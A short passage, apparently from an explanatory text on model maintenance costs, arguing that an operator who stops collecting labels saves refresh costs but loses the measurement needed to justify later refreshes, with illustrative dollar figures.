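If the operator stops collecting labels, it immediately saves the cost of the refreshes but can no longer measure k. After a year, the weekly loss in this example would be $20,800, more than the price of a refresh, but the operator would have no measurement to justify paying for one. If it had let its reviewers go, the price of a refresh could also have risen to $80,000.
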